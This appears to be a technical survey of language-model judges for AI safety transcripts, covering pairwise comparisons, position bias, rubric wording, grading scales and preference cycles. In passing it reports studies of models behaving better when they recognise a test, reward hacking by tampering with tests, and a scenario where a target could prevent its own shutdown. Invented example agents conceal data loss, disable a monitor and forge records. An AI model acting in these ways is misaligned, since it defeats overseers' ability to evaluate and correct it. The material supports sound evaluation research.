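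Other designs need fewer comparisons but rely more heavily on single verdicts. A merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, can order 100 transcripts in at most 573 comparisons, but it treats each verdict as final. Comparing every transcript with one fixed reference takes 99, though Huang and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend heavily on the choice of reference. A single-elimination bracket also takes 99, but it finds a winner without ranking the rest, and one wrong verdict can eliminate the best transcript.

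### Ties and forced choices

If a judge has to pick one of two equally bad transcripts, its answer will look like a preference even though there is no difference. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets its judge answer "no preference" because two answers may be equally right or equally wrong, and a forced choice would add noise. A consistent preference for something irrelevant, such as a more confident tone, does more harm than noise because it can make one of two equally safe models look clearly safer.

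People use a tie option when comparing answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% among closely matched pairs. Language models may hardly use the option, as an experiment below shows, so adding the word "tie" to the instructions doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

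How ties are counted also affects the result. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of transcripts from two models, calls 60 of them ties, and picks the first model's transcript as worse in 25 and the second's in 15. If the ties are dropped, the first model's transcript is judged worse in 62.5% of the remaining pairs. If each tie counts as half a verdict against each model, the figure is 55%. Both figures correctly describe the same verdicts, so a report should state the number of ties.

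The Davidson model adds ties to Bradley-Terry through one extra parameter, ν. The three possible outcomes, i wins, j wins and a tie, have probabilities in the proportions

e^θᵢ : e^θⱼ : ν√(e^θᵢ e^θⱼ).

When two transcripts are equally strong, a tie is as likely as a win for a given transcript at ν = 1, and half of all verdicts are ties at ν = 2. Ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows. At ν = 0, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

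### Realism win rate

Researchers have applied pairwise judgement to safety transcripts mainly to measure how realistic the tests are. Realism matters because a target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, March 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment research blog, describes a measure called realism win rate. The judge receives one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use of a model. It is told that one is synthetic and the other real, and must rank them from least to most realistic, with no ties allowed. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would produce a rate of about 50%.

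The main experiment used five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means tampering with a test instead of fixing the code. In each, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but no honest fix could pass one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge. The researchers ran 50 audits per condition and compared each with 25 transcripts of real coding sessions. With standard Petri, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. The average rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

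Using a fixed set of real transcripts partly makes up for the missing absolute level, because the rate compares the audits with something known. But the result then depends on which transcripts are in the set. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near 0% against a mixed set of coding sessions and chats, even with the added resources. Rewriting the seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding resources to the new version raised it to 19.3%. In comparisons between real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank chats with harmful requests as less realistic. A low realism win rate can therefore result from an unusual or dangerous subject as well as from a clumsy simulation.

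Kissane and colleagues also had the judge rate each transcript on its own, from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The added resources improved these ratings too. But the ratings clustered around a few values, and the judge sometimes confidently labelled real sessions as tests. The win rate varied more smoothly, which the researchers consider an advantage. Some of that smoothness comes from averaging 25 verdicts per audit, whereas the rating used one query.

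The method built on work at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models either compared two transcripts in random order or answered a question about a single one, and the two methods showed similar trends. In the more realistic setting the institute had built for coding tasks, the best model identified which transcript in a pair was the test only 62% of the time.

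*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., September 2026) reused the ranking prompt with newer models, each judging audits of itself. Standard Petri scored 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8, 1% with GPT-5.5 and 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because the judge changes along with the target, these figures don't show which model received the most realistic audits. In a related experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave standard audits 66%. That is above the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably reflects how Haiku judges realism more than how realistic the audits were. The researchers did not check the realism verdicts against human ones.

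Their method for making audits more realistic also provides a small test of scores against comparisons. The auditor drafts and revises its next action, and an instance of the target model selects the most realistic version. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, selecting by comparison raised the realism win rate from 12% to 30%, and selecting by a stated probability raised it to 37%. The test used only 50 seeds, and the researchers treat the two results as similar, so it provides no evidence that comparison selects better.

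### Direct tests of scores against comparisons

The clearest evidence against comparisons comes from general text. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers, and in 9% when it scored them separately. The judges were four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

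In a second test, both answers followed all of their formatting instructions, so a tie was the right verdict. The judges gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. When they compared the answers, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. Coarse scoring might explain some of the identical scores, but the judges also detected real failures when scoring. When one answer broke an instruction and sounded more assertive, scoring still identified the better answer about as often as before, while comparison became much less accurate.

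Landesberg's results favour comparisons. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two. Scoring captured 21.1% of the possible gain over random choice, and comparison captured 61.2%. Scoring produced ties on 59.8% of pairs, and comparison produced ties on 3.9%. On pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels preferred one answer, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner when it compared them, and was right 78.5% of the time. The overall figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage of comparison also did not hold in every test with four candidate answers.

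A tie means different things in the two studies. In the second test by Tripathi and colleagues, the answers were equally good, so a tie was correct. Most of Landesberg's pairs contained a real difference that the scores did not show. The studies also used different judges, and GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the four open-weight ones. Yagubyan found that judges picked clear winners between answers with nearly equal scores, which could reflect either judging errors or real differences that the scores did not show. Neither study used safety transcripts. The rewriting result would be a particular concern there if an agent's confident closing report could influence a judge more than the agent's actions.

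Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that with three or more score levels and no correct labels to check against, even unlimited data may not reveal which of two models is better. One judge might usually give a middle score to transcripts that are nearly safe, while another gives it to ones that are nearly dangerous, and the scores alone can't show which meaning applies. With only two levels, the ranking can be recovered under fairly mild assumptions. Rankings based on comparisons can still be biased, because Bradley-Terry and Elo don't account for a judge that systematically favours some candidates.

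A ranking can also depend on how the tester words the question. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, describes tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one test, a model compared haiku in pairs to produce an Elo ranking. Changing only the template of the comparison prompt reshuffled the ranking significantly, with a "crossover score" of 66 (lower is more stable). Padolsey doesn't give the score's range, so it is hard to tell how far the haiku moved. He recommends scoring against well-defined criteria when the goal is a ranking, although scores also shifted with the format of the scale in his own tests.

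Haiku may be an especially hard case because many are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts on such close pairs do little damage. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two items' strengths, so the change is small when the items are nearly equal. Brocai and Becker tested six small models as judges on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

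Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90). Overall consistency correlated less strongly (0.56), and with only 12 data points that result was not statistically significant. This is reassuring for a tester who wants to find the worst few transcripts in a large and varied set, but it is less helpful for one comparing two versions of the same model, because nearly all the pairs may be close.

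## Position bias and other irrelevant influences

Two versions of the same model tend to produce similar transcripts, and when two transcripts are similar, the judge's verdict may depend on which one it reads first. A tester checks for this by showing the judge every pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of transcripts, each with one from an old model and one from a new model, and asks the judge which is worse, once in each order. In 70 pairs the judge picks the same transcript both times. In 24 it picks whichever comes first, and in 6 it picks whichever comes second. The verdict changes in 30% of pairs, a rate that noise could explain, because a noisy judge also changes its verdict when the order stays the same. The 24 to 6 split is evidence of position bias, because noise alone would split the 30 pairs about evenly and would produce a split at least this lopsided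 about once in 700 tries. Over all 200 queries, the judge picks the first transcript 118 times, or 59%.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, distinguishes position consistency, which is 70% here, from preference fairness, or how far the judge favours one position. An even split between positions doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge might favour the first position for short conversations and the second for long ones, and these preferences could cancel out.

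Small models can be very inconsistent when the order of two answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, all general text, with each pair shown in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 76.2% of pairs with Llama 3 8B, 44.4% with Qwen3 4B and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some of those conflicts are probably noise.

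### Adding position to the choice model

The Bradley-Terry model from the previous section can include the order of the transcripts. Statisticians worked out how to do this in the 1970s, as *DIAL* (2026) notes. If the transcripts shown first and second have strengths θ₁ and θ₂, then

P(first is picked) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂ + β)),

where β is the position term. A positive β favours the first transcript and a negative one favours the second. If the transcripts are equally bad and β is 0.4, the judge picks the first 60% of the time.

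The same β has less effect on the judge's choices when the transcripts differ more in strength. If A's strength exceeds B's by 1, the judge picks A 80% of the time when A is first and 65% when it is second. If the gap is 3, those figures are 97% and 93%. This fits the review's observation that position bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality.

The tester needs both orders to estimate β, the judge's bias toward the transcript shown first. If d is A's strength minus B's, the log-odds of picking A are d + β when A is first and d − β when A is second. Half the sum of these log-odds is d, and half their difference is β. If a judge picks A 80% of the time when A is first and 65% when A is second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.62, so d is about 1.0 and β about 0.4. If the tester ran only the first order, an unbiased judge with a d of 1.39 would give the same 80%.

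Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this for a version of the model that also allows ties. They tested their method on simulated judges whose biases they had set. It estimated almost no bias for the unbiased judge and a strong preference for the first position for the biased one. With only one order, its estimate remained far from the true value. On real summaries, the method detected a systematic order effect in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

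Collecting more verdicts in the same order doesn't correct for position bias. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) criticise leaderboards for trying to compensate for such biases with ever more comparisons. Using a single β per judge is also a simplification. *DIAL* cites evidence that sensitivity to order also varies with the task, so a value estimated on chatbot answers may not hold for agent transcripts.

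### What each remedy removes

In the example, suppose that the 70 consistent verdicts name the new model's transcript as worse 42 times and the old model's 28 times. The result for all 100 pairs then depends on how the tester deals with order:

| Method | New model judged worse | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| New model always first | 66% | 100 |
| New model always second | 48% | 100 |
| Random order for each pair | 57% on average | 100 |
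| Both orders, averaged | 57% | 200 |
| Both orders, changed verdicts dropped as ties | 60% | 200 |

With a fixed order, the tester's choice of which model to show first would decide which one looks safer.

Randomizing the order removes the positional advantage from the average without extra grading, but individual verdicts still depend on position. The verdicts on the 30 order-dependent pairs become something like coin tosses, which adds a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate. That may be acceptable for estimating the rate, but it doesn't help someone decide which transcript in a particular pair is worse.

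Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the randomness of picking one order and keeps the stronger transcript ahead, but a strong position bias still makes the two transcripts look more alike than they are. If the bias β is 3 and A's strength exceeds B's by 1, the judge picks A 98% of the time when A is first and 12% when it is second. The average is 55%, while an unbiased judge would pick A 73% of the time. Fitting β along with the strengths corrects for this, if the statistical model describes the judge well.

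*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, recommends the third remedy, which is to accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise record a tie. No transcript can then win because of its position alone. But a tie might mean that the transcripts are equally bad, that the judge is noisy or that its position bias outweighed a real difference. The two verdicts can also agree by chance. If two transcripts are equally bad and β is 0.4, a judge whose verdicts vary at random will name the same one in both orders 48% of the time.

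The tutorial also suggests telling the judge to ignore the order, or requiring it to write out its reasons before its verdict. A tester would still have to swap the order to check whether either method worked.

Order can matter even when the judge reads only one transcript. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias in rubrics: scores were affected by the order of the score options and, in rubrics with several criteria, by the order of the criteria. The remedy is to shuffle the order and combine the results. A tester using a rubric like Petri's, which has 38 dimensions, could rescore some stored transcripts with the dimensions rearranged.

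### Apologies, citations and friendly endings

Swapping the order of two transcripts can't remove a bias towards something inside one of them, such as its tone, because the tone moves with the transcript. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere, a company that develops language models, measured several such biases in judgements of safety.

Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of replies. Two specialists labelled which reply was safer in the 1,152 pairs about child sexual abuse, and three trained annotators labelled the rest. Eleven judges from five model families then judged which reply was safer at temperature zero, choosing the first, the second or a tie.

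The researchers made four kinds of changes to the replies that should not affect their safety:

- an apology at the start ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), followed by the original reply in full
- a false claim of authority, such as an invented source
- a closing offer to help with something else
- a longer rewording with the same meaning, which Cohere's Command R model wrote

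They also changed the order of the two replies. For the other four changes, they averaged over both orders.

In the first test, tie detection, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The result is the altered copy's share of wins minus the original's. A score of 100 means that the judge always preferred the altered copy, and 0 means that it had no net preference. The second test, win-rate shift, is closer to real use. The judge compared replies from two different models, the researchers altered all of one model's replies, and they measured how far that model's win rate moved. Apologies and position had the largest effects:

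| Judge | Apology, tie detection | Apology, win-rate shift | First position, tie detection | First position, win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 |
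| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology in nearly every pair (98%, according to the abstract). The harmful text was still there in full, so a real agent that apologised and then acted harmfully might get the same credit. Tie detection exaggerates the practical effect, though, because even a very slight preference can decide a comparison between two nearly identical replies. When the replies came from different models, the same apology moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two models with similar safety.

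Most judges called identical replies a tie. When the replies differed, their order shifted the win rate by 4 to 29 points for nine of the eleven judges. Six of those nine favoured the second position and three the first. The hypothetical judge with 24 and 6 order-dependent pairs would have a shift of 18 points, the same as Llama 3 70B.

The other changes had less effect. Fake citations lowered the win rate by up to 8 points and never raised it. Closing offers and longer wording each moved it by no more than 2 points, although some judges tended to choose against wordier copies in the tie test. Tripathi and colleagues found that judges often switched to rewritten answers, but some of those rewrites added assertiveness or flattery as well as length. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's prompt also gave the judges a worked example in which a longer paraphrase counted as a tie, which may have reduced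 the effect of length.

Repeating the judging at temperature zero changed between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts, with GPT-4 Turbo the least stable, but no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. For most of these judges, position could therefore distort a comparison between models far more than random variation could.

Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the bias either. The judges agreed with the labels on 62% to 71% of pairs. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement and a strong preference for apologies, while Command R Plus had the joint-lowest agreement and almost no bias in the tie test. If most of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies.

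Juries, which take a majority vote across several judges, partly reduced these biases. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Sonnet favours the second position about as strongly as Llama favours the first, so when position makes them vote differently, Command R Plus has the deciding vote. The method works less well for apologies, because Sonnet and Llama both favour them and can outvote Command R Plus. This jury still showed some bias towards apologies and position. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose its members using the same results they tested it on, so it might do worse on new data.

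All eleven judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have replaced them, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of these biases in a current judge. The judges also graded single replies, without writing any reasons, and an apology at the start of a long agent transcript may affect a grade less. Both tests are easy to repeat with any judge, partly because the tie test needs no human labels.

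### Rewording the rubric

Later work has tested newer judges on agent transcripts, changing the rubric instead of the replies. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, kept each transcript fixed and rewrote the safety policy the judge had to apply. Some rewrites changed only the sentence structure, some replaced phrases with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), and some moved the exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and its threshold for risk.

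To separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise, the researchers first had each judge grade every transcript three times with the identical policy at temperature zero. They then subtracted the rate at which those runs disagreed from the rate at which rewrites changed the verdict. To check that the judges respond to a real change in policy, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe.

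| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Extra changes from equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were noise and the remaining 1.1% was not statistically significant, although without the baseline it would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording. The effect was significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, moving the exceptions had the largest effect, adding 6.4 and 9.1 points respectively. The largest effect of any single type of rewrite came from changing sentence structure, which added 10.4 points for Gemini.

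In Weng and colleagues' data, judges reacted more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that the reactions were comparable. The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, while equivalent rewrites added at most about 10 points to the rate of changed verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model tested, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than between identical runs. Weng and colleagues call it fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites on clear-cut transcripts, but they didn't subtract the noise from that share.

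The smaller effects still matter. Rewriting the policy switched 2.9% to 7.4% of transcripts between pass and fail, which could reverse a close comparison between two models. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and notes from a review committee changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Results for one rubric don't carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewording of the first policy but the most sensitive to rewording of a second, so testers need to check the rubric they use.

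### Changing the grading scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether language models give equivalent scores on different scales, such as 3 out of 5 and 6 out of 10. Six judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 5,497 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. The items came from six collections of general text and included no safety transcripts.

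The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In terms of variance, it is

ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_error).

When scales are compared, each scale is treated as a rater. The coefficient is 1 if every item gets the same score on all scales after conversion to a common range. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if scores on one scale are systematically higher, which matters to a tester with a fixed cut-off.

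Agreement between the three scales averaged 0.96 on moral choices and 0.95 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements that may be toxic. ToxiGen is the material closest to safety grading. Average agreement was lower on open-ended questions, at 0.74, and was only 0.48 for the small Mistral 7B. The judges ran at temperature 1, so part of the disagreement is probably variation between runs. Grading twice on the same scale would have measured that variation.

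Li and colleagues also had 12 graduate students score 150 of the items on all three scales. The judges' average score agreed most closely with the students' average on the 0–5 scale, with an ICC of 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. The advantage of 0–5 is small, and Li and colleagues note that the best scale can depend on the task. The 0–10 scale did best on the open-ended questions, and 0–100 did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On ToxiGen, the ICC was 0.862 for 0–5, and 0.832 and 0.834 for the other two scales.

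This is a reason to keep the same scale throughout a series of tests, but only a weak reason to replace Petri's scale of 1 to 10. If a developer graded last year's model out of 10 and this year's out of 5, some of the difference in scores could come from the scale, and converting the old cut-off by arithmetic would not fix that.

### Judges that ignore the policy

A judge can also be too steady, keeping the same verdict when a change to the rubric should alter it. Suppose a company adds a rule that its agents must disclose the full contents of any log they delete. The log-file agent from earlier, which reported only that it had "cleared temporary files and some logs", should now fail. If the judge still passes it, the new rule has had no effect on its verdict.

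Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that judges often behave like this. They tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained to classify safety. The judges labelled user requests, and in some tests the replies, as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Human annotators had separately recorded each item's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any new policy.

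Removing the policy altogether changed the judges' average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, which suggests that they already had a similar definition of safety from their training. The researchers then tried two policies that departed from it. One counted all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for help with self-harm. On a set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, over 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed 5% on average.

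The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it had nothing to do with safety. Under a rule that only ball sports are unsafe, most of them labelled text about sports almost perfectly. But when the same rule required them to call truly harmful requests safe, Tiny Aya (a small Cohere model) and the Claude models got 15% to 45% wrong. These are errors for a judge that is supposed to apply someone else's rubric, although labelling harmful requests unsafe regardless of the rule may be desirable in a general safety filter.

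The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies when the instructions used the neutral labels "category 1" and "category 2" and never mentioned safety. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, but it fell from 68% to 49% in one, where the judges applied the stricter policy to replies.

Alloula and colleagues also tested whether judges use new information about a case. They collected 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, which many of the judges would not have seen in training. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. An explanation from a different request had little effect. The judges were more likely to change their verdicts on requests with rare words, which suggests that they use new information mainly when they know little about the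 subject. Agent transcripts could therefore be harder to judge, because the crucial fact, such as what a log contained, may concern a file type or command that the judge knows well and normally treats as harmless.

These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges responded strongly to a more lenient policy, but the two studies used different kinds of policies. Weng and colleagues changed how much the same risks counted, and they deliberately included many borderline transcripts. Alloula and colleagues reversed the usual answer for whole topics. A judge may adjust its threshold easily but still fail to apply a definition that contradicts its training. Testers who write unusual criteria, for instance that a technically true report can be deceptive, should therefore check that the judge applies them.

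The same 13 judges mostly kept their accuracy when the researchers reworded the prompt, so a test of rewording alone would have made them look dependable. A good judge keeps its verdict under irrelevant changes (invariance) and changes it when the behaviour, the facts or the policy changes in a way that matters (sensitivity). Testing for only one of these can mislead, because a judge that ignores the rubric passes every test of rewording, and one that reacts to any edit may seem responsive to new policies.

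A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be insensitive to a change in policy. Suppose a judge has graded 100 transcripts correctly and a new policy should change 15 of the verdicts. If the judge ignores the new policy, it is still right on 85. If it changes 15 verdicts, but only 5 of those should have changed, it is right on 80. The tester can see what went wrong only by measuring accuracy separately on the 15 transcripts whose verdicts should change and the 85 whose verdicts should not.

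## Cycles in pairwise verdicts

Pairwise verdicts are transitive if, whenever the judge finds transcript A worse than B and B worse than C, it also finds A worse than C. If it finds C worse than A instead, the verdicts form a cycle. No ranking fits a cycle, because whichever transcript the tester ranks as worst, the judge has found another one worse. Swapping the order within each pair can't reveal a cycle, because it tests only two transcripts at a time and a cycle involves at least three.

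The result then depends on how the tester combines the verdicts. In a knockout bracket to find the worst of these three transcripts, the one that sits out the first comparison always ends up ranked worst. If A and B are compared first, A advances and loses to C. If B and C are compared first, B advances and loses to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength because each has one win and one loss, so they look equally bad even if the judge was certain of every verdict.

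Cycles can be longer than three, but if the judge has compared every pair without ties, a longer cycle always contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, where "beats" means that the judge finds it worse. If A also beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. If C beats A, then A, B and C do. Researchers therefore usually count triples, although larger tangles, called strongly connected components, need the graph methods of the next section. If transcript i beats wᵢ of the others, the number of cyclic triples among n transcripts is

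n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples. The sum counts the triples in which one transcript beats both others, which is true of every triple that isn't a cycle.

### Cycles caused by noise

Suppose A really is worse than B, and B worse than C, and the judge gets each of the three comparisons right with probability q, independently of the others. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In one, only the comparison of A and C is wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q). In the other, only that comparison is right, which has probability q(1 − q)². The chance of a cycle is the sum,

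q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

If a judge ranks each pair correctly with probability q = 0.8 and its errors are independent, the chance of a cycle among three transcripts is 16%, compared with 25% for a judge that guesses at random. If the tester asks about each pair three times and takes the majority verdict, accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6% and the chance of a cycle falls to about 9%.

Real judges are usually more accurate on A and C, which differ most, so they produce fewer cycles than this. If A, B and C are spaced one unit apart in strength in the Bradley-Terry model, the judge is right 73% of the time on neighbouring pairs and 88% of the time on A and C. Cycles then appear in 13% of cases, compared with 20% if the judge were right 73% of the time on all three pairs. Under this model, noise also produces cycles equally often in both directions, so finding the same cycle in the same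 direction over many repeats of the three comparisons suggests a cause other than noise.

### Cycles caused by several criteria

A judge with no noise at all can produce a cycle if it weighs several criteria. Take three invented agents:

| Agent | Harm | Intent | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X deletes a customer database by accident and reports "some data loss" | worst | least bad | middle |
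| Y defies an order by switching off a monitor for an hour, and admits it | middle | worst | least bad |
| Z knowingly skips a backup check, with no ill effect, and forges the record of it | least bad | middle | worst |

Suppose the judge decides which of two transcripts is worse by a majority of three criteria: harm, intent and concealment. If X is worse than Y on harm and concealment, Y is worse than Z on harm and intent, and Z is worse than X on intent and concealment, the judge will return this cycle every time. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with criteria in place of voters.

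A judge might instead be inconsistent about which criterion it uses. If it picks one of the three at random for each query, it finds X worse than Y two times in three, and likewise for the other two pairs. Majority voting then makes the cycle more likely:

| Queries per pair | Chance of a cycle, noisy judge (q = 0.8) | Chance of a cycle, judge with a random criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 33% |
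| 3 | 9% | 42% |
| 11 | 1% | 68% |

A fixed weighting removes the cycle because it gives each transcript a single total, and totals can always be ranked. But if the judge awards 3, 2 and 1 points on each criterion and the criteria count equally, all three agents tie at 6. Someone still has to decide whether harm matters more than concealment, because querying the judge more times can't answer that question.

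Cycles of this kind occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) took language models' results on a multiple-choice knowledge test and compared each pair of models by treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes. It concludes that cycles are widespread when accuracy and efficiency measures are combined. The search was lenient, though, since it tried every combination of three measures and counted a subject as having cycles if it found even one.

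Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise can explain the cycles in language models' own choices. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, on funny jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. Each model saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and in four wordings. If a model has a single ranking plus noise, and picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and order fixed. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

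A statistical model in which each query draws on one of several rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a model with a single ranking. Conflicting beliefs about a fact, as well as different values, can cause cycles. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B usually placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population but sometimes placed it third. The evidence for several rankings is indirect. Chawla and colleagues had no independent check on the rankings they inferred, and they acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could produce the same pattern.

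### Comparing cycle rates with chance

A judge that picked at random would make a quarter of triples cyclic on average, so a cycle rate of 4% is about a sixth of the random level, and a rate of 20% is close to it. The highest possible rate is not far above a quarter. It is 36% among eight transcripts (20 of 56 triples) and 26% among 100.

On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. By the formula above, a judge would have a cycle rate of 15.3% if each verdict had about an 81% chance of matching a fixed ranking. That ranking need not be correct, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, even if the longer answers were worse.

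### Cycles in chatbot comparisons

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature zero. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities into one preference between 0 and 1.

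The hard count is the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models' answers are non-transitive. For GPT-4-Turbo, it was 4.0% when the three models clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it stayed between 20.9% and 22.9% whichever models were compared, close to the 25% expected from random choice. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

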